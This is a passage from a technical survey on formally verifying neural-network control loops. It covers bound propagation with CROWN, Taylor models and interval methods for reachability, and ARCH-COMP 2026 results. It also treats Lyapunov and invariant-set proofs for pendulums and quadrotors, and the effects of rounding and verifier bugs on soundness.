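The library's own relaxations gave a set 3.3 times smaller in volume but took seven times as long. In four dimensions, that makes the sides of the grid version's set about 35% longer, a moderate loss in each variable. The test does not show which choice is better for a given amount of time, because the grid version could have bounded seven smaller boxes in the same 88 seconds.

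The other test compared cuts at any step with cuts of the initial set only. Both versions stopped after producing 96 subproblems.

| Instance | Where the verifier cuts | Time (seconds) | Volume of the final set (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Any step | 107.9 | 5.40 |
| Unicycle | Initial set only | 86.1 | 7.39 |
| Attitude control | Any step | 2,619 | 0.271 |
| Attitude control | Initial set only | 2,272 | 0.453 |

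Cutting later states shrank the final sets by factors of 1.4 and 1.7, or about 8% per side. It also took 25% and 15% longer, so the advantage would be smaller at equal running time. The attitude control property did not need this much splitting, since CLIPPER proved it in 3.5 seconds in the main experiment. Cutting later states is a modest improvement on these two systems, and nobody has yet measured its effect on a loop with a learned plant.

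CLIPPER never used its third kind of action, splitting neurons, because its score ranked cutting a state higher on every benchmark. The controllers are small, and most of the relaxation error comes from the plant formulas. In the unicycle's first boxed pass, only 7 neurons were unstable. The braking follow-up did not use neuron splits either. The experiments therefore don't show that splitting states and neurons together works better than splitting states alone. A ReLU dynamics network would be a more informative test, because all of the plant's relaxation error would then come from unstable neurons. A verifier could remove that error either by splitting the neurons or by narrowing the state that feeds them.

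## Bounding controller and plant with separate methods

Earlier sections mostly compared whole-graph bounds with methods that pass the control to the plant as an interval. A verifier that bounds the two parts separately can get tighter bounds by passing the control as a linear function of the state. It can compute this function with CROWN and then use another method for the plant. If the controller outputs −2x and the plant's state x changes at the rate x + u, the plant method substitutes −2x for u and gets −x, just as the joint graph does.

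Bounding the controller and plant separately also allows a different method for each. Physical plants run in continuous time, and CROWN has no relaxation for solving a differential equation. Researchers therefore combine CROWN with older methods for bounding the solutions of differential equations, mainly Taylor models and mixed-monotone interval methods.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model encloses a function in a polynomial plus an error interval. Sums, products and compositions of Taylor models are also Taylor models, because terms above the chosen degree can go into the interval.

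For a differential equation, the tool guesses an error interval and then checks the guess. Suppose the rate of change of x is −x, the initial value x₀ lies in [−1, 1], and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. A first approximation at time τ is (1 − τ)x₀. Guess that its error never exceeds ε. Integrating the rate of change along (1 − τ)x₀ ± ε gives

(1 − τ)x₀ + τ²x₀/2 ± τε,

which differs from the approximation by at most 0.005 + 0.1ε. The guess is valid if this is no larger than ε, so ε = 0.0056 is enough. The state at the end of the step is then 0.9x₀ ± 0.0056, and the true solution is about 0.905x₀. The error bound also holds at every moment within the step, which a discrete-time graph cannot provide.

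The result is still a function of x₀, so a rotating set causes little trouble. In the earlier example of a square turning 45° per step, the linear part rotates exactly and returns to its original width after eight steps. Only the error intervals need new boxes. If each step adds an error of δ to both coordinates, the error bound after eight steps is 36δ if the tool boxes the accumulated error at every step, and 9.7δ if it tracks each step's error separately.

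### Interval methods that follow the faces of a box

A mixed-monotone method treats the lower and upper limits of a box as the states of a system with twice as many variables. Simulating this larger system once gives a box around the reachable set at every moment. Each upper limit has to rise at least as fast as its coordinate can rise anywhere on the face where the coordinate equals that limit, so the method only has to bound the coordinate's rate of change on that face.

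Bounding the control separately on each face preserves part of its dependence on the state, as in the earlier linear example with two state variables.

*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* compares three ways to get the control range from CROWN, for a vehicle with four state variables and a controller with two layers of 100 ReLUs. Using the range over the whole box gave much larger reachable sets than evaluating the same linear bounds on each face, and took about as long. Running CROWN again for each coordinate took much longer and hardly improved the result.

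The method still discards all dependencies between coordinates. For the undamped oscillator discussed earlier, a square box grows by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535, in one full turn, although the true set returns to its starting position.

*Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025) avoids most of this growth by rotating and stretching each face to cancel the linear part of the motion, which it finds by linearizing the plant around a simulated centre trajectory. The distance from the centre to a face then changes only because of curvature and disturbances. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system with a repeating orbit, 500 steps took 0.008 seconds after compilation. The final set passed entirely through the initial one, which verifies that the orbit is stable. None of the paper's examples contains a neural network.

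### What CROWN-Reach and immrax keep

CROWN-Reach bounds the controller with auto_LiRPA and the plant with Flow*, a library for Taylor models. Published descriptions differ on how it connects them. Sasaki and colleagues report that it symbolically combines the Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds. Shen and Chou write in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (May 2026) that tools of this kind typically pass only intervals between the two methods, for example by converting a Taylor model to a box before running CROWN.

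Both descriptions could be accurate. CROWN normally needs a box to compute its relaxations, but the tool can still apply the resulting linear functions to the original Taylor model. The control then keeps its linear dependence on the state, and precision is lost because CROWN relaxes the controller over corners of the box that no trajectory reaches. CROWN-Reach's proof for the unicycle supports this reading because it covers 50 control steps with no reported split, which would be surprising if the plant received only an interval.

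The tool immrax has two modes. One uses the box method with CROWN bounds, which it evaluated face by face for adaptive cruise control. The method by Jafarpour and colleagues is a more complete version that first adds the coefficients from the two paths. immrax's other mode uses the turning polytopes, with CROWN bounds whose upper and lower slopes are equal.

Both modes assume that the controller reacts continuously, but in the competition benchmarks it updates the control at fixed times and holds it in between. The face argument depends on continuous reaction, because a held control was computed from an earlier state, which may not have been on the face the tool is checking.

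### Equal slopes make a network's output a Taylor model

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, allows both the controller and the plant to be neural networks. Its Taylor models use linear polynomials, with an optional term for time multiplied by state. The number of coefficients therefore grows with the square of the number of state variables, compared with the cube for full quadratic models. The arrays also keep a fixed size, which suits graphics processors.

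A linear Taylor model is equivalent to two parallel linear bounds. CROWN's lower and upper bounds usually have different slopes, so DiffReach forces the slopes to be equal. The bounds on one network's output then form a linear Taylor model that the next network or formula can use directly.

The state reaches a network in the form

c + Az + r,

where z is the position in the original set and r is the accumulated error. DiffReach adds a linear layer that computes this sum at the front of the network. Both z and r range over boxes, so CROWN can run on the extended network without enclosing the state itself in a box. The coefficients of z become the new linear part. The new error interval has to include the gap between the two parallel bounds as well as the old error multiplied by its coefficients.

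The proof in the paper's appendix uses the same constant for the lower and upper bounds, which leaves out the gap. The formula in the main text has separate constants, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up. Code that followed the appendix literally would be unsound.

For an unstable ReLU, the usual parallel lines have slope λ = u/(u − l):

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l).

These parallel lines have a constant vertical gap of −lu/(u − l), while DeepPoly's lines meet at one end of the range. The parallel lines enclose one to two times as much area as DeepPoly's. Fast-Lin used the same relaxation, and CROWN later let the slopes differ.

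The two bounds have to be parallel from the start. On [−1, 1], the parallel lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2 are 0.5 apart. If a tool instead took the bounds 0 and x/2 + 1/2 and then converted them to their average slope of 1/4, the error interval would be 1 wide.

In the hand-worked loop, equal slopes of 1/2 give the control as

u = −x/2 − 1/4 + e, with |e| ≤ 1/4.

The plant's neuron then receives x/2 − 1/4 + e, which lies in [−1, 0.5], and a second pair of parallel lines bounds its output.

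| How the control reaches the plant | Next state |
|---|---|
| As an interval | [−1.5, 2] |
| Joint graph, lower slopes 0 | [−1, 2] |
| Linear model, usual parallel lines | [−1.33, 1.25] |
| Joint graph, optimized slopes | [−1, 0.5] |
| Linear model, shared slope 1 for the controller | [−1, 0.5] |

The last two rows are exact. With a shared slope of 1, the controller's ReLU lies between x and x + 1. These lines are twice as far apart as the usual ones, but they prove that the plant's neuron is always off. Bounding the two networks separately therefore loses no precision in this example if the slope is right. That slope is hard to find because the narrowest relaxation of the controller is not the best one for the loop. A method that uses a joint graph can find it by taking gradients of the final bound. A differentiable tool like DiffReach could in principle do the same, but its published method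 does not include such a search.

For a continuous-time loop, DiffReach bounds the controller at each control update and adds the control to the state as an extra variable with zero rate of change. It then bounds the plant's state with Taylor models until the next update. For a learned discrete-time plant, it applies CROWN to one step of the network and carries the linear model to the next step.

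### Speed and tightness of DiffReach

The discrete-time test ran a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons and random weights for 10 steps from 128 initial sets. DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as CROWN on the unrolled network, while CROWN's sets were slightly tighter. By the earlier operation count, cutting the graph after each step reduces the number of operations by only about a factor of 10 at this horizon, so much of the speedup probably comes from the implementation. The test had no feedback controller, so it does not measure how well equal slopes preserve the dependence of control on state.

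The continuous-time comparison was with immrax, on a quadrotor whose dynamics were given by formulas. immrax ran slightly faster, but up to 95% of its runs overflowed and produced infinite sets. Its bounds remained loose even when the initial set was split into 64 pieces. Shen and Chou describe immrax as an interval method, so the result probably does not apply to its newer polytope mode.

Splitting takes little extra time on a graphics processor. Using eight pieces reduced the volume of one computed set from 91.9 to 27.6 and increased the time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty gradient steps reduced the volume to 18.2 in 108 milliseconds. In the planner, such steps adjust the actions, so some of this reduction may come from a different plan rather than a tighter bound.

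Two larger tests covered 100 steps each, apparently with formula-based plants. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 samples. The computation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. A planar arm with 10 joints and 40 state variables was harder:

| Method | Horizontal width of hand position | Vertical width | Time (seconds) |
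|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 samples | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| DiffReach, one piece | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

The sampled widths are lower limits, so the true excess is somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

### Training and planning with the computed sets

DiffReach is differentiable, so Shen and Chou add the size of the reachable sets to the training loss. The extra term is log(1 + V), where V is the sum of the widths of all coordinates over all steps. They start training with one-step predictions and a large initial set, then lengthen the horizon and shrink the set.

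In one of their two tasks, the controller and the plant model are both neural networks. A robot pushes a T-shaped object, and the state is five numbers that give the object's position and angle and the pusher's position. The controller and the network that predicts the rates of change each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The planner uses a separate discrete-time model with three layers of 96 neurons. The other task uses a quadrotor with a neural controller of the same size and 12-variable equations of motion. Its planning model is a network that predicts only the three position coordinates.

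Across 1,000 initial sets per task, the extra loss term made the computed sets much smaller and worsened prediction or tracking only slightly. Discrete and continuous time differ clearly in longer quadrotor runs. The table gives the median ratio of computed to sampled volume.

| Horizon | Learned plant, discrete time | Neural controller, continuous time | Same controller, 8 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
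| Original | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 3 times as long | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 5 times as long | 1.89 | 18.62 | 6.24 |

The continuous-time ratios leave out runs whose computed sets became infinite. Splitting reduced the share of these runs from 42% to 24%. The discrete-time problem is easier in other ways too, since it has only three state variables and follows fixed actions instead of a controller.

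The planner samples many action sequences, computes reachable sets for each, and penalizes sequences whose sets could enter an unsafe region. It did about as well as ordinary planning under small disturbances and succeeded more often under large ones, especially on the quadrotor. On a real Kuka robot arm, it replanned about 10 times per second, or 5 with gradient refinement, but the hardware test was only a demonstration. Shen and Chou suggest adding calibrated error bounds to allow for model error.

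### ARCH-COMP 2026

The 2026 competition tested four tools that treat controller and plant separately. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes, which are linear images of boxes, for the network. The table gives proof times from Sasaki and colleagues, in seconds. "Open" means the tool ran but did not decide the property, and a dash means the organizers list no result.

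| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | refuted | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | open | 67.3 | – | 824.7 |
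| Double pendulum, more robust | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
| Airplane | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | open |
| Spacecraft docking | open | – | – | open |
| Navigation, standard | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | open |
| Navigation, robust | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Cart-pole | 227.2* | open | – | – |

CORA's cart-pole proof, marked with an asterisk, covers an initial set whose sides are 40% of the required length, which is under 3% of the required volume. For attitude control, the organizers' table lists immrax's result as a refutation, but their text describes a proof.

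On the twelfth benchmark, aircraft collision avoidance, CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved three of eight cases and refuted the other five. JuliaReach tried four cases, proving two and refuting two. All of these took less than half a second.

immrax's times are not directly comparable, because continuous feedback changes the problem. It refuted the single pendulum property, which the other three tools proved for a controller with fixed update times.

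CROWN-Reach proved the most properties in the table, 11 compared with CORA's 10 on the full initial sets. It relied heavily on splitting, using 225 pieces for the double pendulum and 640 for the standard navigation controller. The server specification lists a 64-core processor but no graphics card, which may have slowed CROWN-Reach. All the plants are formulas, so the competition gives no direct evidence about learned plants.

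### When to separate the two networks

Separate methods have the clearest advantage when the plant is a differential equation, because Taylor models bound the actual solution throughout each time step. A joint graph needs discrete steps, and a proof for those steps does not cover the states in between. Euler's method can also change the motion, as it probably did for the TORA cart.

How well a tool handles rotating sets depends mainly on what it carries from one step to the next. Boxes grow, while linear models and turning polytopes follow the rotation. An unrolled graph also follows it, but requires a lot of computation over long horizons. By the earlier count, bounding 50 unrolled steps takes about 50 times as many operations as bounding the steps one at a time.

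If the plant is a learned discrete-time network, there is no differential equation to solve, and the joint graph contains every operation exactly. Bound propagation through the joint graph can also use different slopes for the upper and lower bounds and tune them for the final result. The joint approach should help most in large networks, where the error from equal slopes can build up over many layers, and when the control depends strongly on the state. A linear model of the controller preserves the linear part of that dependence but treats the remaining error as independent of the state. No published experiment has compared the two approaches on the same loop with a trained controller and a trained plant.

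A verifier could also join the two networks within each step and pass a linear Taylor model between steps. It could then tune the controller's slopes for their effect on the next state, and its running time would grow only linearly with the horizon.

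## One-step proofs that hold for all time: stability and invariant sets

Bounds on 50 steps don't cover step 51, and any longer finite horizon has the same limit. A proof about one step can cover all later ones if it shows that a set of states S is forward-invariant, meaning that whenever x is in S, the next state g(x) is in S too. A loop that starts in S then stays in S forever, because the same proof applies at every step. If S contains no unsafe states, the loop never reaches one.

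The interval [−1, 1] is an invariant set of the hand-worked loop, which maps it to [−1, 0.5]. The first upper bound on the next state, 2, was too loose to show this, but the optimized bound of 0.5 on one copy of the loop proves that a state starting in [−1, 1] stays there forever. The analysis of the taxiing aircraft ended similarly, when the set of reachable grid cells stopped changing and so mapped into itself.

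A box is often the wrong shape for an invariant set. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45° and shrinks it by 10%. Every trajectory spirals into the origin, but the corner (1, 1) of the square [−1, 1]² moves to (0, 1.27), which is outside the square. The disc of radius 1 shrinks to radius 0.9, so it is invariant.

### Lyapunov functions

A loop can stay in an invariant set without ever settling down or reaching its target. In the hand-worked loop, every negative state stays exactly where it is. To prove that a loop converges to an equilibrium x*, where g(x*) = x*, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed fraction κ in each step:

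V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its initial value. With κ = 0.1, V is at most about 0.5% of its initial value after 50 steps. In the rotating example, the squared distance from the origin is a Lyapunov function because each step multiplies it by 0.81. The region of attraction of x* is the set of states from which the loop converges to x*, and a Lyapunov proof certifies part of this region.

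The natural set to certify contains all states with V(x) < ρ for some threshold ρ. Its boundary is usually curved, while alpha-beta-CROWN needs a box. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a box B around the equilibrium and let S contain the states in B with V(x) < ρ. The verifier has to show that every x in B satisfies at least one of these conditions:

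- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is in B

To see why this is enough, take any x in S. The first condition fails at x, so the second holds. Then V(g(x)) is at most (1 − κ)V(x), which is below ρ, and g(x) is in B. The next state is therefore also in S, and the same argument applies at every later step. Without the requirement that g(x) be in B, the state could leave B for a point where V is small but may later increase.

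Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box B and then certified only the largest region V(x) < c that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues could not meet this requirement for a two-dimensional quadrotor, because a gradient search always found states that violated it. Even when V falls everywhere in B, the certified region is smaller than necessary. In one of their examples, the state x has two variables, the next state is 0.9x, and V is the squared distance from the origin. On the square [−1, 1]², the old method certifies the disc of radius 1, while the new one certifies the whole square. The square has 27% more area than the disc, but in six dimensions the cube has 12 times the volume of the ball.

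The computation graph for this check outputs V(x), V(g(x)) and the coordinates of g(x). For g(x) to be in B, two inequalities must hold per state variable. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN rewrites such combinations of inequalities as a list of either-or statements and accepts a statement on a sub-box as soon as its bounds prove either alternative there. With six state variables there are 13 statements, each of which pairs V(x) ≥ ρ with one other inequality. Yang and colleagues repeat the check with different values of ρ to find the largest one that passes.

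### V(x) and V(g(x)) need a joint bound

In this graph, the current state reaches the output through one copy of V directly and through the other copy by way of the controller and the plant. Suppose that the next state is 0.9x, V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.05. The verifier has to show that

0.9|x| − 0.95|x| ≤ 0.

On the sub-box [0.5, 1], V(g(x)) is at most 0.9 and 0.95V(x) is at least 0.475, so bounding them separately cannot rule out a violation of up to 0.425. If the verifier bounds the difference as a single output, the terms combine to −0.05x, which is at most −0.025, and the sub-box passes.

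Splitting the range into sub-boxes is a poor substitute for the joint bound. With separate bounds, the upper end of each sub-box can be at most 5.6% above its lower end, so covering the range from 0.001 to 1 takes 128 sub-boxes. No number of sub-boxes can cover the states next to zero, because on [0, r], however small r is, V(g(x)) can be as large as 0.9r and V(x) as small as 0.

The joint bound works on [0, r] but fails on [−r, r], where both neurons in |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) are unstable and the upper bound is 0.9r. A cut at zero makes both neurons stable, but repeatedly halving an interval such as [−1, 2] never produces a cut exactly there. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, where the allowed margin shrinks to zero.

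### Pendulums and quadrotors

Yang and colleagues trained each controller together with its Lyapunov function. They repeatedly used gradient steps to search for states that violated the condition, and trained on the states they found. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN only after training.

All the plants in this work are formulas. The networks are the controllers, some of the Lyapunov functions and, in two tasks, an observer that estimates the state from measurements. These networks are very small. For example, the quadrotor controllers have two layers of eight neurons, and the Lyapunov function V used with them is quadratic.

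With an observer, the controller no longer receives the true state. The verifier must then cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of inputs. The graph also contains the plant's formulas twice, once for the true state and once for the estimate. For the quadrotor with an observer, the measurements are six distances from a lidar sensor, and the check has eight inputs.

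The controller's formula subtracts the network's output at x* and adds the correct equilibrium control, so x* is exactly an equilibrium. A learned plant would need a similar correction, because a trained network's equilibrium will usually be slightly off. In a residual next-state model, subtracting N(x*, u*) from N(x, u) would correct the error. The competition benchmark LSNC-ReLU uses a trained ReLU model of the quadrotor, and it shows that alpha-beta-CROWN can also check stability with a learned plant.

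### Training on the verifier's bounds

A controller can pass every search for violations and still be hard to verify, because the search doesn't measure how loose the bounds are. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes the bounds in training. For each sub-box of B, auto_LiRPA computes an upper bound on the worst violation, and gradient steps on the networks' weights reduce that bound. The final version appeared at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026.

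Bounds over all of B would be far too loose to train on, so the method splits B into sub-boxes during training. For the quadrotor, it started with 46,336 sub-boxes. After every pass through the data, it halved those it could not yet verify, and it ended with 29 million, 95.6% of which passed without further splitting. alpha-beta-CROWN can load these sub-boxes instead of starting again from B.

The training loss also needs a term that rewards a large region. Otherwise, training could satisfy the condition by making V(x) ≥ ρ almost everywhere, which would leave almost no states in the certified region.

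The table compares the two methods. "Region" is the volume of the certified set, which Shi and colleagues estimated by counting grid points. The last two columns show the verification time from the full box and from the loaded sub-boxes.

| System | Inputs | Region, Yang | Time, Yang | Region, Shi | Time, full box | Time, loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 239 | 33 s | 505 | 12.4 s | 1.8 s |
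| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 18.3 | 39 s | 20.8 | 19.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum with observer | 4 | 6.3 | 94 s | 12.2 | 48.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | – | 1.35 | 68 s | 2.7 s |
| Planar aircraft (PVTOL) | 6 | – | – | 47.0 | 109 s | 16 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.3 | 1.1 h | 54.4 | 144 s | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with observer | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | over 12 h | 0.8 h |

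For the quadrotor without an observer, certified training made verification about 27 times as fast, and loading the sub-boxes made it another three times as fast. With an observer, the whole speedup depends on loading the sub-boxes, since the proof from the full box did not finish within 12 hours. That comparison somewhat understates the new method's advantage, because its region is 164 times as large.

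The older proof covered about 0.0007% of the box's volume and the newer one about 0.11%, or 164 times as much. The increase is much smaller when measured by width, because the box has eight dimensions. Sets shaped like the box with those volumes would span 23% and 43% of its width in each direction, which is less than a doubling.

Even with these gains, the last proof in the table required checking 2.7 billion sub-boxes. Training took two hours, so training and verification together took much less time than the older verification alone. On the smaller systems, certified training often took longer than the older training method. Shi and colleagues say their main limitation is that the method is restricted to low-dimensional systems, and they suggest splitting neurons during training as a possible remedy.

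### An invariant set for a fixed controller

Both methods change the controller until a proof succeeds. A regulator certifying a manufacturer's controller cannot change it. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) keeps the controller fixed and looks for an invariant set, without requiring convergence to an equilibrium.

They treat the whole controlled system as one network that maps the current state to the next. If a box mapped into itself, alpha-beta-CROWN could prove it directly, but few systems have an invariant box. Song and colleagues therefore train a second, invertible network T that changes the coordinates. In the new coordinates z = T(x), one step of the loop is

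next z = T(g(T⁻¹(z))).

They fix a cube in the new coordinates and train T until sampled states in the cube stay there for three steps. alpha-beta-CROWN then checks whether the entire cube maps into itself. If it does, the states x for which T(x) lies in the cube form an invariant set. For any x in this set, z = T(x) is in the cube, so the next z is too, and T⁻¹ maps it back to a state in the set. This argument holds for any invertible T, so a successful proof is valid even if T is poorly trained, although poor training can make the check fail.

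For the rotating loop, a suitable T stretches each ray from the origin so that the unit disc becomes the square [−1, 1]². The loop shrinks the disc by 10% in every step, so it also shrinks the square by 10% in the new coordinates, and the proof for a box succeeds.

An invertible network can contain ordinary networks. In a common design, each layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the others. To invert the layer, one recomputes the shift and scale from the unchanged coordinates and undoes them.

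Song and colleagues tested 45 controllers they had trained with reinforcement learning. As in the stability experiments, the plants are formulas. The pendulum and the cart-pole come from Gymnasium, a library of simulated control tasks, and the PVTOL aircraft comes from Yang and colleagues' code. The table gives the volumes of the invariant sets, and its last column gives the volume the experts had asked for.

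| Plant | State variables | Controllers | Sets found | Median volume | Preferred volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.31 | 1.80 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| PVTOL | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.012 | 51.2 |

The baseline, which was the method by Yang and colleagues with the controller frozen, found no set for any of the 45 systems. That method was not designed for a frozen controller, and it also attempts a harder proof. A controller trained by reinforcement learning may hold a pendulum almost upright without ever settling at the exact equilibrium. In that case, no Lyapunov function exists for the equilibrium, though an invariant set around it may. The result therefore shows that the new method works on these systems, but not that it is better at the task the older method was built for.

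The new method was faster on all 40 pendulum and cart-pole systems. The baseline was faster on the five aircraft systems, partly because it failed quickly. These comparisons are between successful and failed runs, so they are weak evidence of which method is faster.

In most coordinates, the PVTOL sets are at least half as wide as the experts wanted, and in some they are wider than the experts wanted, but they have only about 0.02% of the preferred volume. A typical set fills about 0.3% of the smallest box around it, so it must be thin and slanted or curved. An operator would therefore have to compute T(x) to tell whether a state is in the set, because checking six separate ranges would not be enough.

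### Between the samples

A discrete-time proof does not cover the time between samples. To cover it, Song and colleagues propose enlarging the invariant set by the furthest distance the state can move in that time and checking that the enlarged set is still safe. They assume that standard methods can give this distance, and suggest neglecting it when the sampling period is short enough.

The distance is not always negligible. The typical pendulum set includes speeds up to about 1.55 radians per second. If the controller samples every 0.05 seconds, the angle can change by about 0.08 radians between samples, which is a tenth of the set's width.

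Enlarging the set afterwards also requires the discrete model to give the exact state at each sample. With Euler's method or a learned plant, the real state differs slightly from the predicted one at each step, and the error carries into the next step. The box then has to map into a smaller box, with a gap on every side at least as large as the one-step error. The hand-worked loop has no such gap at its lower end, since −1 maps to −1.

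For continuous time, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a condition on the rate of change of V, which depends on V's gradient. auto_LiRPA adds nodes for this gradient to the graph and bounds them like any other nodes. The verifier also has to show that the motion points into the box wherever the certified region touches the box's faces. The paper reports that such checks ran 40 to 10,000 times as fast as dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints.

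### Thin margins near the equilibrium

The required decrease in V is κV(x), which vanishes at the equilibrium, so any looseness in the bounds there can make the proof fail. Splitting the box at the equilibrium solved this problem for V(x) = |x|, but not for V(x) = x². With next state 0.9x and κ = 0.05, the best linear bounds on [0, r] still allow a violation of about 0.17r². This is positive for every r > 0, so the proof can't be completed by splitting alone.

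Li and colleagues' sample code, which has κ = 0.1, therefore accepts any violation below ε = 10⁻⁶ instead of requiring it to be at most zero. In the example with x², sub-boxes next to the equilibrium then pass once r is below about 0.0024.

The tolerance weakens the conclusion by an amount that is easy to calculate. If V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ε in every step, then after t steps

V ≤ (1 − κ)^t V(x₀) + ε/κ,

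where x₀ is the initial state. With the values in the sample code, V is guaranteed to fall only to about 10⁻⁵. For V(x) = x², that is a distance of 0.003 from the equilibrium. The loop might circle at that distance forever. For a drone that has to hover this hardly matters, but the proof no longer shows convergence to a point.

In their continuous-time work, Li, Zhong and colleagues exclude a small region around the equilibrium x*. Their V is the output of a network that need not be exactly zero at x*, so violations near x* are unavoidable. The theorem then guarantees that every trajectory enters the excluded region in finite time and stays there.

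The same formula covers disturbances, including the error of a learned plant. If a disturbance can raise V by at most ν per step, the set V(x) < ρ stays invariant as long as ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the disturbance can add up to 0.1 to V per step, which is 100,000 times the tolerance in the sample code. This margin is comfortable at the outer edge of the region but shrinks to almost nothing at the centre.

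### Rounding

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that proving properties in exact arithmetic is the wrong goal, because the proofs may not hold when the network runs in floating point. Floating-point results depend on the precision and on the order of additions. In single precision, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

Rounding affects a Lyapunov proof much as a tolerance does. If all rounding errors together change the computed violation by at most ε, the loop still converges to the region where V ≤ ε/κ. A single-precision operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so in a small network without extreme weights, the total error should be far below the margin of 0.1 available at the outer edge.

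Near the equilibrium, rounding errors can be as large as the decrease the verifier has to prove. Yang and colleagues' neural V subtracts the network's output at x* from its output at x. If both outputs are around 1, each has a rounding error of about 10⁻⁷, however close x is to x*. With κ = 0.1, the required decrease is smaller than this error once V drops below 10⁻⁶.

The requirement that g(x) be in B and the check that a cube maps into itself also have no built-in slack. A verifier could add slack by using a slightly smaller box as the target. Song and colleagues already train towards a cube 0.5% smaller, but their final check uses the full cube.

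GPUPoly rounds every coefficient outward (directed rounding), which keeps the computed bounds conservative. This takes extra memory and computation, which seems acceptable for controllers with a few dozen neurons.

Another approach is to verify the program as it runs on the machine, including its number formats. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers for this purpose. Earlier attempts had mixed results because the tools did not scale to large networks and, in some settings, often gave wrong answers.

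### Errors in the verifier and in the question

A verifier can also be wrong because of an ordinary programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice on difficult problems, where nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) exposes them by including false properties with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports one of these properties as proved must contain an error.

The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers: alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou 2023. The first two both use auto_LiRPA, whose developers have since fixed the bug found there. Because one bug in this library can affect both tools, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

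The verification competition has adopted the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every instance had a counterexample. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list a version that also includes a residual network, whose skip connections resemble those in a closed loop.

SoundnessBench covers only part of what the stability proofs rely on. Its networks are small and consist of linear layers, convolutions, ReLUs and reshaping. The proofs for pendulums and quadrotors also use relaxations of sines, cosines and products, which SoundnessBench does not test. A loop with a ReLU controller and a ReLU dynamics network would mostly use operations that the benchmark tests, though the Lyapunov function may add others, such as the products in a quadratic V.

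A correct verifier can still check the wrong condition if the code specifies it incorrectly. Yang and colleagues found such an error in the code for an earlier stability method. For the PVTOL aircraft, the method was supposed to exclude only a small cube around the equilibrium, where all six coordinates are below 0.1 in absolute value. The code took the minimum of these absolute values instead of the maximum, so it skipped every state with at least one of them below 0.1. This excluded 47% of the box instead of the intended one millionth. After the earlier group corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on this system.

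Machine-checked software could rule out programming errors in the bound computation. *TorchLean* (2026) implements bound propagation in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. It includes interval bounds with a proof of soundness, a basic forward pass with linear bounds, and a CROWN-style backward pass. Slope optimization and branch-and-bound were in progress when the paper appeared in February.

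The search for good slopes and splits may not need a proof. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give valid bounds, so an ordinary program could do the search. The checked program would then only have to confirm that the final sub-boxes cover B and recompute the bounds for each one. For the quadrotor, it would still have to process tens of millions of sub-boxes.
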